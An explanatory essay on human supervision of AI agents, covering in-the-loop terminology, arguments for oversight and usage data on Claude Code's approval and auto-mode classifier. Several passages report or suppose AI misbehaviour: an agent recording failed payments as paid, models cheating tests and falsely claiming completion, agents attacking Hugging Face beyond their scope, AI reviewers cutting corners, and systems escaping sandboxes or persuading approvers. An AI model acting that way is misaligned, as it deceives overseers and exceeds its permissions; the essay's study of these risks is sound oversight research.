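# Human supervision of AI systems: how much alignment and robustness need it, and who does it

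## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person who has to act before an automated system can complete a step. Engineers and military planners used the phrase well before the current generation of artificial intelligence (AI), and it now appears in policy papers, company rules and product manuals as a remedy for the mistakes of AI systems. Many writers use the phrase more broadly. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply it to any approach in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. The wider activity is called supervision, which means anything people do to direct, check, correct or stop an AI system, whether in training or in use.

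Much of the current argument is about AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out many steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A user can read a chatbot's answer before anything else happens, but an agent acts as it goes along. Mitchell and colleagues list the ways this can go wrong, from silently deleted files to unauthorised payments.

Suppose an online shop loses sales because card charges sometimes fail when the network is slow. An engineer asks a coding agent to make the payments system retry failed charges. The agent reads the existing code, writes a plan, edits several files, writes and runs tests, and deploys the new version. As payments engineers know well, a timeout means only that no answer reached the shop's computer. The bank may already have taken the money, so a retry could charge the customer twice unless both attempts carry the same identifier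 and the bank's system discards the repeat.

### Alignment and robustness

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves intend. Definitions differ on whose intentions count. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's US Senate testimony about powerful AIs that act "not as intended by their developers". In the shop there are at least three parties: the company that trained the model, the engineer who typed the request and the customer whose card is at stake. Their intentions may differ slightly.

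Robustness is how well a system keeps working in unusual, changed or hostile conditions. In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense asks for AI that is "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing".

A system can be aligned without being robust, and vice versa. An aligned but fragile coding agent does what the engineer meant, including retries with identifiers, and works well under ordinary conditions. But it mishandles a bank response code it has never seen, or follows a line that a stranger has planted in an error log to look like an instruction. A robust but misaligned agent handles the unfamiliar code and ignores the planted line, but when the engineer asks for fewer failed payments, it records failed charges as paid. Stress tests would not expose this fault, because the agent does it reliably under any load and nothing breaks.

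Fragility and misalignment call for different kinds of help. The shop needs someone who can take over in conditions that a fragile agent handles badly. To guard against misalignment, it needs someone who knows the purpose of the request and compares the result with it.

### Three positions

The clearest definitions of the human's role come from the debate on weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorts robotic weapons by how much a human is involved. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and fires only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop does both by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop does both without any human input.

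The shop could set up its coding agent in any of these ways. With the engineer in the loop, the agent stops before each edit or command and waits for her approval. With her on the loop, it keeps working while she watches a log of its actions and can press a stop button. With her out of the loop, it edits, tests and releases the change overnight, and she learns of it in the morning.

These positions apply to particular steps, though people often speak as if they applied to whole systems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, engages only targets an operator has selected. That class includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on the target without further help. The operator is in the loop for choosing the target but not for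 the missile's flight. Similarly, an engineer who approves the agent's plan and then leaves it to run is in the loop for the plan but not for its execution.

Official definitions also differ. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) points out that the 2012 US directive used "autonomous weapon system" both for weapons with a human on the loop and for those with no human supervision. *Losing Humanity*, also by Human Rights Watch, counts even a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the operator makes no practical difference. It cites an army lawyer who supported such weapons but warned against an operator who is "merely a rubber stamp".

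Speed is the usual reason for moving a person from in the loop to on the loop. The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts certain operator-supervised defences against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. Its general rule is that designers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't specify whether the person must be in the loop or on it. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and now foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational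 decisions". Both statements can be true, depending on which decisions are classed as critical.

Mitchell and colleagues also trace the phrase to two origins outside the military. In aviation and process control, the human was a pilot or plant operator who watched automatic equipment and stepped in to prevent harm. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more such equipment does, the less practised the operator is when it fails. In machine learning, the human supplied data by labelling examples for a model to learn from. The engineer at the shop now has all three roles. When she clicks "approve", she is supposed to be preventing harm and authorising an action, and the agent's developer may also use her click to train the next model.

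### What a supervisor does, and when

People can supervise an AI system while developers train it, action by action while it works, or in an audit afterwards. Manheim and Homewood similarly divide supervision into before, "in-flight" and after. To the usual three positions relative to the loop they add a fourth, the human after the loop, who examines what the system has already done. Across these stages, "supervisor" covers at least six jobs, which look like this in the shop.

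| Job | When | What the person can see | What the person cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating outputs | In training, perhaps months before the shop uses the agent | Sample answers or pieces of code, often side by side | This payments system, or anything the agent will do in it |
| Setting the goal | Before the work starts | The request, and the files and accounts open to the agent | The cases nobody thought to mention, such as a charge that went through before the timeout |
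| Approving actions | During the work | One command or edit, with the agent's explanation | How this step will combine with later ones |
| Reviewing finished work | Before release | All the edits together, and the test results | Real customers, real banks and any condition that the tests leave out |
| Auditing | After release | Logs, complaints, and totals that disagree with the bank's | Events that nobody logged |
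| Carrying responsibility | Throughout | Mostly what the others report | Most of the detail |

The rater's influence is the least visible of these and reaches furthest, because ratings shape how the model behaves for every later customer. Manheim and Homewood class such training as a control that developers put in place in advance. If someone retrains the model to reverse its safety training, the shop gets an agent without the restraint that the raters helped to build, and nobody at the shop will have seen that restraint added or removed.

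The engineer who approves actions has the opposite difficulty, since she is close to the work but has too much of it to review. Mitchell and colleagues describe an agent producing plans, reasoning text, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a person can check them. The explanation beside the "approve" button may not help, because an agent's account of its reasoning can differ from what drove the action. They cite research in which experienced developers took two shortcuts with coding agents. The developers assumed that the agent would do what its plan said, and that code which passed its tests was correct. Either assumption would let the double charge through. The agent does retry failed payments, as its plan said it would. It also wrote both the code and the tests, so if it overlooked the bank's late answer in one, it probably overlooked it in the other.

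One person often holds several of these jobs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat them as roles that an organisation assigns. In their hospital example, three people share the oversight of an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. The radiologist who uses the tool also corrects its errors for individual patients. A system designer monitors results across many scans for signs that accuracy is drifting, and can retrain the model. A compliance officer can demand retraining in response to patient reports. Each of them has information that the others lack. In the shop, an engineer who reviewed one of a hundred agent-written changes would not see a rise in refunds across the whole set, but a colleague in accounts easily would.

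Carrying responsibility differs from the other jobs on the list because a person can do it without looking at anything. The Pentagon has tried to tie it to those other jobs in its software work. Its rules, in force since 8 September 2026 and described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, keep developers fully accountable for code that AI generates. Developers must treat that code as unverified input and have a human review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. A payments company could adopt the same rules. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them real power to prevent it.

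### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood use "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's work to prevent failures, and "oversight" for review after the event and for the policies and management that surround the system. "Supervision" covers both. A spending limit that the agent cannot exceed and an approval that it must wait for are forms of control, while a monthly inspection of its logs is oversight. They argue that oversight meant to prevent harm has to lead to control at some point, since an alarm is of little use if the person who hears it cannot stop the machine.

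The usage of "human in the loop" and "human oversight" is not settled. Gaube and colleagues call the whole activity "human oversight" and include the power to intervene in their definition. The distinction also depends on what one counts as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe it as an automated system under outside oversight or as a single system with a human in the loop, and the inspector rejects the same products either way. Manheim and Homewood still want the manager to write down which description applies and what the inspector is there to catch.

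Oversight after the event can be enough when the shop can correct a mistake later, but mistakes it can't undo need control. An auditor who finds two hundred double charges on Friday is too late to prevent them on Tuesday, but the shop can refund the customers, much as banks reverse some fraudulent transactions when they detect them in time. If the agent's change had written card numbers into a public log, refunds would not make those numbers private again.

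Researchers disagree about how much control a person can exercise while an agent writes code. Manheim and Homewood think real-time oversight of code changes in complex systems is not meaningful, because even their developers very often do not understand what a change will affect. They would rely on tests or formal guarantees instead. Mitchell and colleagues think advance testing cannot cover everything a flexible agent might do, so somebody has to assess its actions as they happen. Neither paper measures how much control people have. One is a critical review that proposes a framework, and the other is a self-described position paper.

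Keeping a human in the loop may mean live approval or later review, and the two suit different dangers. A person watching an AI agent can recognise a command that deletes the customer database and stop it. Live approval works less well for a harmful change to twelve lines of a payment system's retry code, which can look harmless to an engineer who doesn't know how the bank behaves after a timeout. A slower review by someone who knows payments would work better there, along with tests that the agent did not write.

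### Need, presence, effect and number

Debates about the human in the loop tend to run several questions together, and the answers can come apart.

Whether a person is needed depends on the task and on what else guards against failure. Manheim and Homewood accept that some uses, such as a text adventure game, can arguably do without oversight or control. Others, such as a car's fuel injection, run too fast for anyone to follow, so engineers supervise them in advance by setting limits. At the shop, a new colour for the checkout button may need nobody, but people's money depends on the retry logic.

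An engineer's approval is easy to find in a log, but it proves little beyond the fact that a person was present. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which someone's whole job is to approve decisions the computer has already made, and they call the result a "veneer of human oversight".

Gaube and colleagues would judge whether the person is effective by how far supervision makes harm less likely and less severe. To be effective, the engineer must have the relevant information, notice it, read it correctly, and then have the authority, skill and time to act. She may fail at any of these points, or because of automation bias (accepting a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong) or approval fatigue (losing attention after too many requests). The shop could at least partly check how effective she is by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many she catches, as Mitchell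 and colleagues suggest.

The number of people needed to supervise AI agents depends on what counts as effective supervision. The number of agents one supervisor can handle is known in management as the span of control. An engineer can supervise fifty agents if a click is enough, but perhaps only a few if she must understand each change to the payments code before it goes live. Adding supervisors doesn't always solve the problem. Gaube and colleagues examined the case of an AI system used in hiring and found two officially designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility.

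## Why might alignment and robustness need human supervisors?

By April 2025 the AI safety researcher Nina Panickssery had posted a short note on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. She thought that people who expect rapid automation often underestimate how useful human experts will remain for oversight, auditing, accountability and setting strategy, though she acknowledged that she might be arguing against a caricature. She wrote that humans in the loop "will be critical for ensuring alignment and robustness", and predicted that people would realise this and want skilled experts to supervise and direct AI systems. She didn't explain why humans would be critical.

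In a May 2026 essay on his blog Noahpinion, *Your future job will be to keep AI on task*, the economist Noah Smith predicts that in 10 or 20 years people's main productive function will be to keep increasingly autonomous systems on task. He expects human work to shift gradually from technical tasks to checking what AI delivers. His model worker is Bill Lumbergh, the tedious boss in the film *Office Space*, who pesters engineers for paperwork and so, however clumsily, keeps their work directed at the company's goals. Smith treats verification (checking whether a particular output is correct and is what someone wanted) as almost the same job as alignment, because as AI improves at questions with objective answers, the checker is left to judge whether the boss or the company wanted the result. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly expect controlling AI to take up a growing proportion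 of people's jobs, though their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, assumes a world without superintelligent systems.

At least four arguments could support the safety half of Panickssery's claim, and they would justify very different amounts of human work.

### People set the goal

Smith's main argument begins with the premise that people decide what counts as a good result. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues defend a strict version of this premise in *Human-AI Complementarity*, calling humans "definitionally the source of information about human values". They mean that nothing is a human value unless humans hold it. If nobody would endorse an AI system's action even after careful thought, the action isn't aligned, whatever the system computed. People can still misreport their values, for example when they are rushed or asked a badly framed question.

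A further premise is that people can't state everything they want in advance. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives an example in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. A chief executive asks an AI system to design a factory, then realises from the blueprint that she left an important goal out of her instructions. Contractors and local officials may know other things that the system was never given, some from private conversations. Similarly, the engineer at the online shop may realise only when she reads the agent's plan that she would accept more failed payments to avoid any risk of charging a customer twice.

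What people want also changes, and so do the facts that bear on it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise how two proteins bind. The help is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and then the same help may be dangerous. Using AI may also change people's values, for instance by making them more willing to let machines act alone. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". Developers therefore have to keep checking what people want, but the system may have helped to form the opinions of the people they consult.

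The most serious objection is that an AI system that predicts people well enough would not need to consult them. Bridgers and colleagues had imagined people reviewing a constitution, a written set of principles for an AI system to follow. A commenter replied that a committee of reviewers is a physical system, so an AI system that predicts physical systems well can predict the committee's verdict and use that as feedback. If the prediction is right, consulting the real committee adds nothing, and it may do harm because a real committee can be manipulated. In a later reply, Bridgers and colleagues granted that good prediction of human preferences could change how much people take part.

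Someone still has to check that the predictions are accurate, and in a new kind of situation the only direct test is to ask people, though a sample is enough. A developer might put a few hundred hard cases to real committees each year and let the system predict the rest. Smith accepts that a system could in principle know people better than they know themselves, though he thinks current ones are very far from it. He then says that a superintelligent system would probably have its own goals. His argument now relies on the risk of misalignment instead of people's special knowledge of what they want.

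The argument from goals supports human input, but that input need not involve much labour. Customers and patients say what they want without being employed to do so, and the shop's engineer typed her request in a minute. One practitioner quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) expects AI to take over much of the routine work of checking that systems are trustworthy, and thinks that only defining the product will stay human. A company with one product may need only a handful of people for that. Smith would answer that wishing for the right thing is hard work and takes a fairly sophisticated understanding of what one wants. The amount of work depends on how often instructions leave a choice open to the system, which he does not estimate.

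### Failures nobody foresaw

Robustness is a separate reason for human supervision. Developers can't list every failure in advance, and in general they can't prove that none will happen. Großmann reviews computer science results on the limits of such proofs. For simple neural networks, checking a non-trivial alignment property over every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. For systems that can run any program, the question is undecidable, so no procedure can answer it correctly every time. These are worst-case results, and engineers can still verify some narrow systems, but no general method can certify every system. Small failure rates also add up at scale. A system that fails once in a million actions and takes ten million actions a day fails about ten times a day.

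Human inspectors have the same limits, since a person who reads an agent's logs has also seen only a finite number of cases and can't certify the next one. The argument for human supervision therefore needs the further premise that a second checker with different blind spots will catch some of what the first one misses.

The value of that difference is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent's own tests overlook 10 per cent of its faults, and a second checker also overlooks 10 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook the same fault 1 per cent of the time. If their mistakes coincide exactly, the figure stays at 10 per cent and the second checker is useless. In between, when each checker misses a share *p* of the faults and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that slips past both is

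*p*² + *r p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 10 per cent and *r* at 0.5, 5.5 per cent of faults get past both checkers. If the second checker is instead a tired engineer who misses 60 per cent of faults, but independently of the agent's tests, 6 per cent get past both. On these invented figures, a mediocre human with different blind spots would catch about as many of the remaining faults as a very good AI checker with similar ones.

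That comparison also shows a weakness in the argument. The checker has to be different, but it could be an AI system from another company or ordinary test software. Smith doubts that AI checkers are impartial enough. He cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2026) in which language models screening CVs favoured CVs they had written themselves. The researchers found ways to cut this bias by about half, but Smith points out that people first had to decide they didn't want it.

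Humans' differences from AI systems can also make supervision harder. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* of "alien mistakes", which reviewers may struggle to spot because a human colleague would seldom make them. In their example, a research agent builds a test for hidden scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's subject to the model being tested. The mistake is trivial to fix once noticed, but a reviewer used to human errors has little reason to check the file name.

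### A system cannot vouch for itself

Suppose the shop asks its agent whether the new payments code does what the engineer intended, and the agent says yes. An aligned agent would say this, but so would a misaligned agent that benefits from approval. The answer is evidence only to the extent that a misaligned agent would be less likely to give it.

Developers have reasons not to assume their systems are aligned. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute cite developers' own figures on how models behaved when given impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Großmann quotes an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into a 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted the attack was outside its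 intended scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

If an agent can't vouch for itself, another agent could check it, but the checker may be unreliable too. Smith calls this the problem of who will guard the guardians. He reports that when the researcher Ryan Greenblatt used AI systems to review work by AI systems that had cut corners, the reviewers often cut corners too. A chain of checkers has to end with a checker that people have other reasons to trust, and on this argument that checker is a person.

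Bowkis and colleagues describe, and then criticise, a well-developed alternative that proceeds in small steps. Researchers establish that one generation of AI agents isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Those agents help to show the same of a slightly more capable generation, which then helps with its own successor. If each step is small enough, the agents at that step can do the necessary research, and people gradually hand over more of the work.

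Their objection doesn't depend on sabotage. At each step, somebody has to combine the results of many experiments into one estimate of the probability that the next generation is safe. Researchers can't measure alignment directly in the situations that matter most, because they can't release a dangerous system to see what it does. They use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge what the results imply. Fifty experiments that share a false assumption provide much weaker evidence than fifty independent ones, and agents built from the same model are likely to share assumptions. Physicists could abandon the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, when experiments contradicted it, but a developer may not discover that a safety estimate was overconfident until after releasing the system. Even a modest risk adds up over repeated handovers. If each of ten handovers had an independent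 2 per cent chance of an undetected failure, the chance of at least one would be about 18 per cent.

Human review alone would not solve this. Bowkis and colleagues define the troublesome tasks as ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training makes the problem worse, because a model that learns from human approval tends to keep the errors that reviewers overlook. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* pointed out that developers can measure an AI system's capabilities by something as plain as revenue, but can judge its alignment only through "potentially faulty human judgement". A reviewer may have the right aims and still be unable to tell whether the work is sound. This argument is the best reason not to leave supervision to AI alone, but such supervision needs people who can follow the work, and there may be few of them.

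### Someone has to answer

When an AI system does serious harm, people expect somebody to explain it, pay for it or be punished. Knowing this makes whoever is responsible more careful. An AI system has no money, licence or liberty to lose, so a human has to face these penalties. Smith expects that even if AI does all the hard parts of science, a human scientist will stay on to make sure the results are real, because researchers who put their names to fraudulent or unchecked work face penalties. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate to people, but don't restrain AI systems in the same way.

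The weak premise is that whoever is accountable for the work will also check it. The programmer Kyle Kingsbury, quoted in Willison (2026), expects companies to employ some people as "meat shields", who are accountable for the AI systems they supervise. His examples include lawyers whom courts penalise for submitting AI-generated falsehoods, and subcontractors whom a company can conveniently blame. A company can also pay compensation or insure itself without employing anyone to check the work.

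Penalties lead to supervision only where the person who would be penalized can prevent the harm. Lee thinks this is common in banking and health care, where the people who sign off on big decisions know they won't lose their jobs for holding too many meetings or asking for too much documentation. If he is right, fear of blame could keep many reviewers employed, including some whose reviews achieve little.

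### Delay and false comfort

The most common objection to human supervision is that people are slow, which puts companies that rely on them at a competitive disadvantage. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), companies that keep strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that cede control to AI, perhaps until they could no longer compete. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives the case of a cyber-defence system that patches a flaw in seconds. Waiting for human approval would slow it down, so the company will remove that step. The engineer Charity Majors, whom Willison quotes in a post of 4 June 2026, describes the same pressure inside software teams. She writes that teams that don't adopt AI could be out of business before the transition is over, but that those that do can ship code faster than their engineers can read it.

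Carlsmith extends the point to safety research. If AI develops quickly, we may have to make superintelligence safe quickly too, and humans are "slow, and scarce". On that view, the need for alignment is a reason to automate the supervisors' work.

Lee replies that companies already choose how much delay to accept. A video game start-up may skip formal code review, while a large hospital system may test an update for months because its mistakes can do more harm. Many decisions also have to be carried out in the physical world. An AI system might design a factory in five minutes, but building it will still take months or years, so a week of review adds little delay. For other decisions, he would put each agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that holds only the files it needs, and have people review the finished work.

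This answer works well for factories but poorly for cyber defence, where an attack continues while defenders wait. It also assumes that the sandbox will contain the system. One reader objected that a capable enough system could break out or persuade the human approver, and the attack on Hugging Face has since made a breakout less hypothetical. Another reader doubted that decision-makers would insist on understanding a superhuman system's proposals, since people often defer to experts.

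Another objection is that a supervisor's presence can make things worse. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, says the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people, so they get on with the technical discussion. They picture somebody capable and watchful, and stop asking whether anyone could do the job. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), a regulation that excluded systems with a human role gave companies a legal reason to claim a "human in the loop" without saying what that person did. And if a developer trains the next model on a tired supervisor's approvals, that model may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without careful checking. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the human rater "can become the exploitable part of the reward channel".

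Defenders of human supervision can fairly reply that this objection is about bad supervision. Mitchell and colleagues themselves want better supervision and reject the view that alignment will make it obsolete, partly because an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail some of them. But the objection means that defenders also have to show that the supervision will be good enough in practice. Adding a weak reviewer lowers safety if it leads a company to drop its other safeguards, even though a good reviewer would have raised it.

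### If AI systems do the new jobs too

The sharpest objections to Panickssery's forecast are in the replies to her note. One commenter accepts that oversight, auditing and accountability are jobs, and that an economy can survive losing most of its old jobs, as it did when about 95 per cent of farm jobs disappeared. Displaced farm workers could move into work that machines couldn't yet do. But the commenter suggests that AI systems might do the supervisory jobs better than people from the first day, so people would never hold those jobs long enough to become good at them.

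One answer is that the interval has already begun. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who said in 2026 that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and still can't do any 2022 job from start to finish. Smith likewise sees software engineers moving from writing code to reviewing it. So people already hold some of these jobs, which counts against the strict version of the objection but doesn't show how long they will keep them.

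Another answer comes from Smith's earlier work on comparative advantage, the idea that it can make sense to leave a task to someone who is worse at it. According to Kevin Drum's blog Jabberwocking, Smith thinks AI will be so valuable that companies will save it for the most valuable tasks and leave others to people. Am I Stronger Yet?'s *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* disputes the simplifying assumptions behind this argument. Even if Smith is right, his answer is hard to reconcile with Panickssery's claim, because people would be left with the less valuable tasks, which would hardly include the checks that are critical for safety.

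The reply's other objection is that a misaligned AI system could do supervisory work well for its own reasons, even the work of turning human wishes into goals for other systems. Good work would earn it trust and wider authority, which are useful for almost any aim. According to the reply, even if the system did every task well, this could lead to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many small acts of delegation, or to a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in capability after which earlier safety measures fail.

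If the danger doesn't show up in the quality of the work, Panickssery's claim about safety is stronger, because a spotless record would no longer show that a system was safe to leave in charge. But her forecast that people will realise human supervisors matter is weaker. Employers would see only the spotless record and the lower price, so many may not realise it.

### From one person to many

Even if every AI system needs some human supervision, the work may not employ many skilled people. Total review time equals the number of items, times the share that people check, times the time per check. Suppose the shop's agents make 2,000 changes a month and a proper review takes half an hour. Reviewing every change would take 1,000 hours, or about seven full-time engineers. Reviewing one in twenty would take 50 hours, a third of one engineer's month. If the agents then produced ten times as much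 and the shop checked one change in two hundred, review would still take 50 hours.

The share of decisions that people review can fall as confidence in the system grows. An energy-industry practitioner in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* supports a human in the loop at the start and then expects to "incrementally release the human". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sorting decisions by stakes, so that a person approves individual decisions only if they exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. For the rest, people watch for exceptions or review overall results. This arrangement keeps people involved at every level of stakes but may need very few of them.

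In most businesses, cost determines what share of changes people review. A review is worth paying for if it costs less than the loss it prevents on average, which is the chance of a fault times the chance that the reviewer catches it times the loss it would cause. Suppose one in 200 of an AI agent's changes has a fault that would cost a shop $20,000, and an engineer catches half of these faults. Each review then saves $50 on average, so a $40 review is worth paying for. If a better agent makes a fault in only one change in 1,000, the saving falls to $10 and the shop will stop paying for reviews. An AI checker that removes four in five faults before the engineer sees the changes has the same effect.

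People may also give better agents more dangerous work. If the shop lets the improved agent handle changes where a fault would cost $100,000, the saving returns to $50 and the engineer keeps her job. Panickssery's forecast therefore holds only if the volume and stakes of AI work grow at least as fast as error rates and the share under review fall, and if human reviewers keep catching faults that cheaper checkers miss.

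## How closely are AI systems supervised in use, and by whom?

Most of the evidence on how people supervise AI agents at work comes from the companies that sell the agents, because those companies hold the logs. The most complete records are for Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. Anthropic gains when customers let its agents run for longer, so its interpretations call for some caution, though it also publishes figures that are unfavorable to its products.

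### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with software that customers built on Anthropic's models. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions.

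Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newcomers with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and when it stops.

Rates of auto-approval and interruption can rise together because approving each command and interrupting the agent are partly substitutes. An engineer who approves every command has little reason to interrupt, since the agent already stops at each step and she can refuse there. When she turns approval off, she moves from being "in the loop" to "on the loop" and can correct the agent while it works only by interrupting it. Her interruptions will therefore go up even if she makes as many corrections as before.

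That is probably not the whole explanation. If the interruption rate in each mode stayed fixed and only the share of unapproved sessions changed, from 20 to 40 per cent, people would have to interrupt 1 per cent of turns when approving and 21 per cent when not to raise the average from 5 to 9 per cent. That is a very wide gap. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may be better at sensing when to step in, and that they may take on harder tasks that need more human input.

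Not every interruption catches a mistake. When a model sorted 500,000 of them by cause, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had got enough help to carry on alone. The 91 per cent of turns that experienced users left alone are also hard to interpret, because the user may have watched closely and been satisfied, or may have been away. Anthropic fairly concludes that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight", but we can't tell from the interruption rate how many of them were watching.

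Watching is usually feasible, since half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. The longest turns are harder to watch, and they tended to get longer between October 2025 and January 2026. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in that period, then fell somewhat.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Requests for approval made up 11 per cent. Human supervision therefore depends partly on the agent asking for it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

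### How approval became automatic

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and describes replacing the human approver with a classifier, in this case an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each action.

The agent can read and search files without going through the classifier, and it can edit files inside the project folder because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is tuned to block too much. If it flags an action, it checks that action again more slowly. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and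 a person has to decide.

In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. But it let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's engineers wrote that for someone who reads every prompt carefully, the new arrangement is "arguably a regression".

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user, was optional at first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would use it from 14 August. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan kept the choice for the time being, so that their administrators had time to review the change. On 22 October, Anthropic added that most Claude apps would get the same default the following week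 on the Pro, Max and Team plans. New users who don't change their settings therefore no longer review individual actions, except those that the classifier or the agent sends back to them. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

By August users were approving 97 per cent of commands, which Anthropic took as a sign that many were clicking by reflex. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because an attentive engineer would also approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless. A better measure is how many dangerous commands people approve. Anthropic tested this separately by showing a dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers, and most approved it.

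The settings people chose in ordinary use are better evidence. About 62 per cent of users had at some point switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The classifier would add a check to those sessions where there had been none. But a new default mainly affects people who never chose a setting. Users who had picked their own default got at most a one-time invitation to switch, so some of the least supervised sessions may well stay unchanged.

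People treated plans quite differently, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude presented for approval. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, while changing course is still easy, and the user can compare it with what she wanted. Approving the fiftieth shell command of the afternoon is a narrow technical decision, and the answer is nearly always yes. At the online shop, a plan to retry failed card charges gives the engineer a chance to ask about customers who have already paid, which a request to run tests does not. A rejected plan was not necessarily dangerous, though, since the user may only have preferred another approach.

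Anthropic also compared manual and automatic approval in real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automatic approval. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen the approval mode themselves, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people or projects using each mode.

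OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. OpenAI's earlier browser agent, Operator, relied more on its user. According to *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* (Shivam, 2026), Operator could hand control back to the user when it met a problem it couldn't solve, and it involved a human in riskier actions.

Companies that have adopted automatic approval still have people check the results. At Adobe, agents build and verify pricing pages, and engineers receive the finished changes for review. Nuro, a self-driving company, runs research agents overnight and has people review the agents' work in the morning. These are Anthropic's accounts of its own customers, and they don't include how long the morning review takes or how much the reviewers find.

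### What users decide and how well it goes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that people using Claude Code made, on average, about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and 20 per cent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). One would expect people to keep most of the planning for themselves if they reject plans far more often than commands. The study covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, sorted them into planning and execution, and credited each one to the user or to Claude.

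A typical session had about four turns, and each user message led to around ten actions. A novice's message typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to twelve actions and 3,200 words.

"Expert" here means expert at the task at hand. A model rated each user on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. An accountant who has never written Python can count as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which rules the script must enforce and notices the case the script gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

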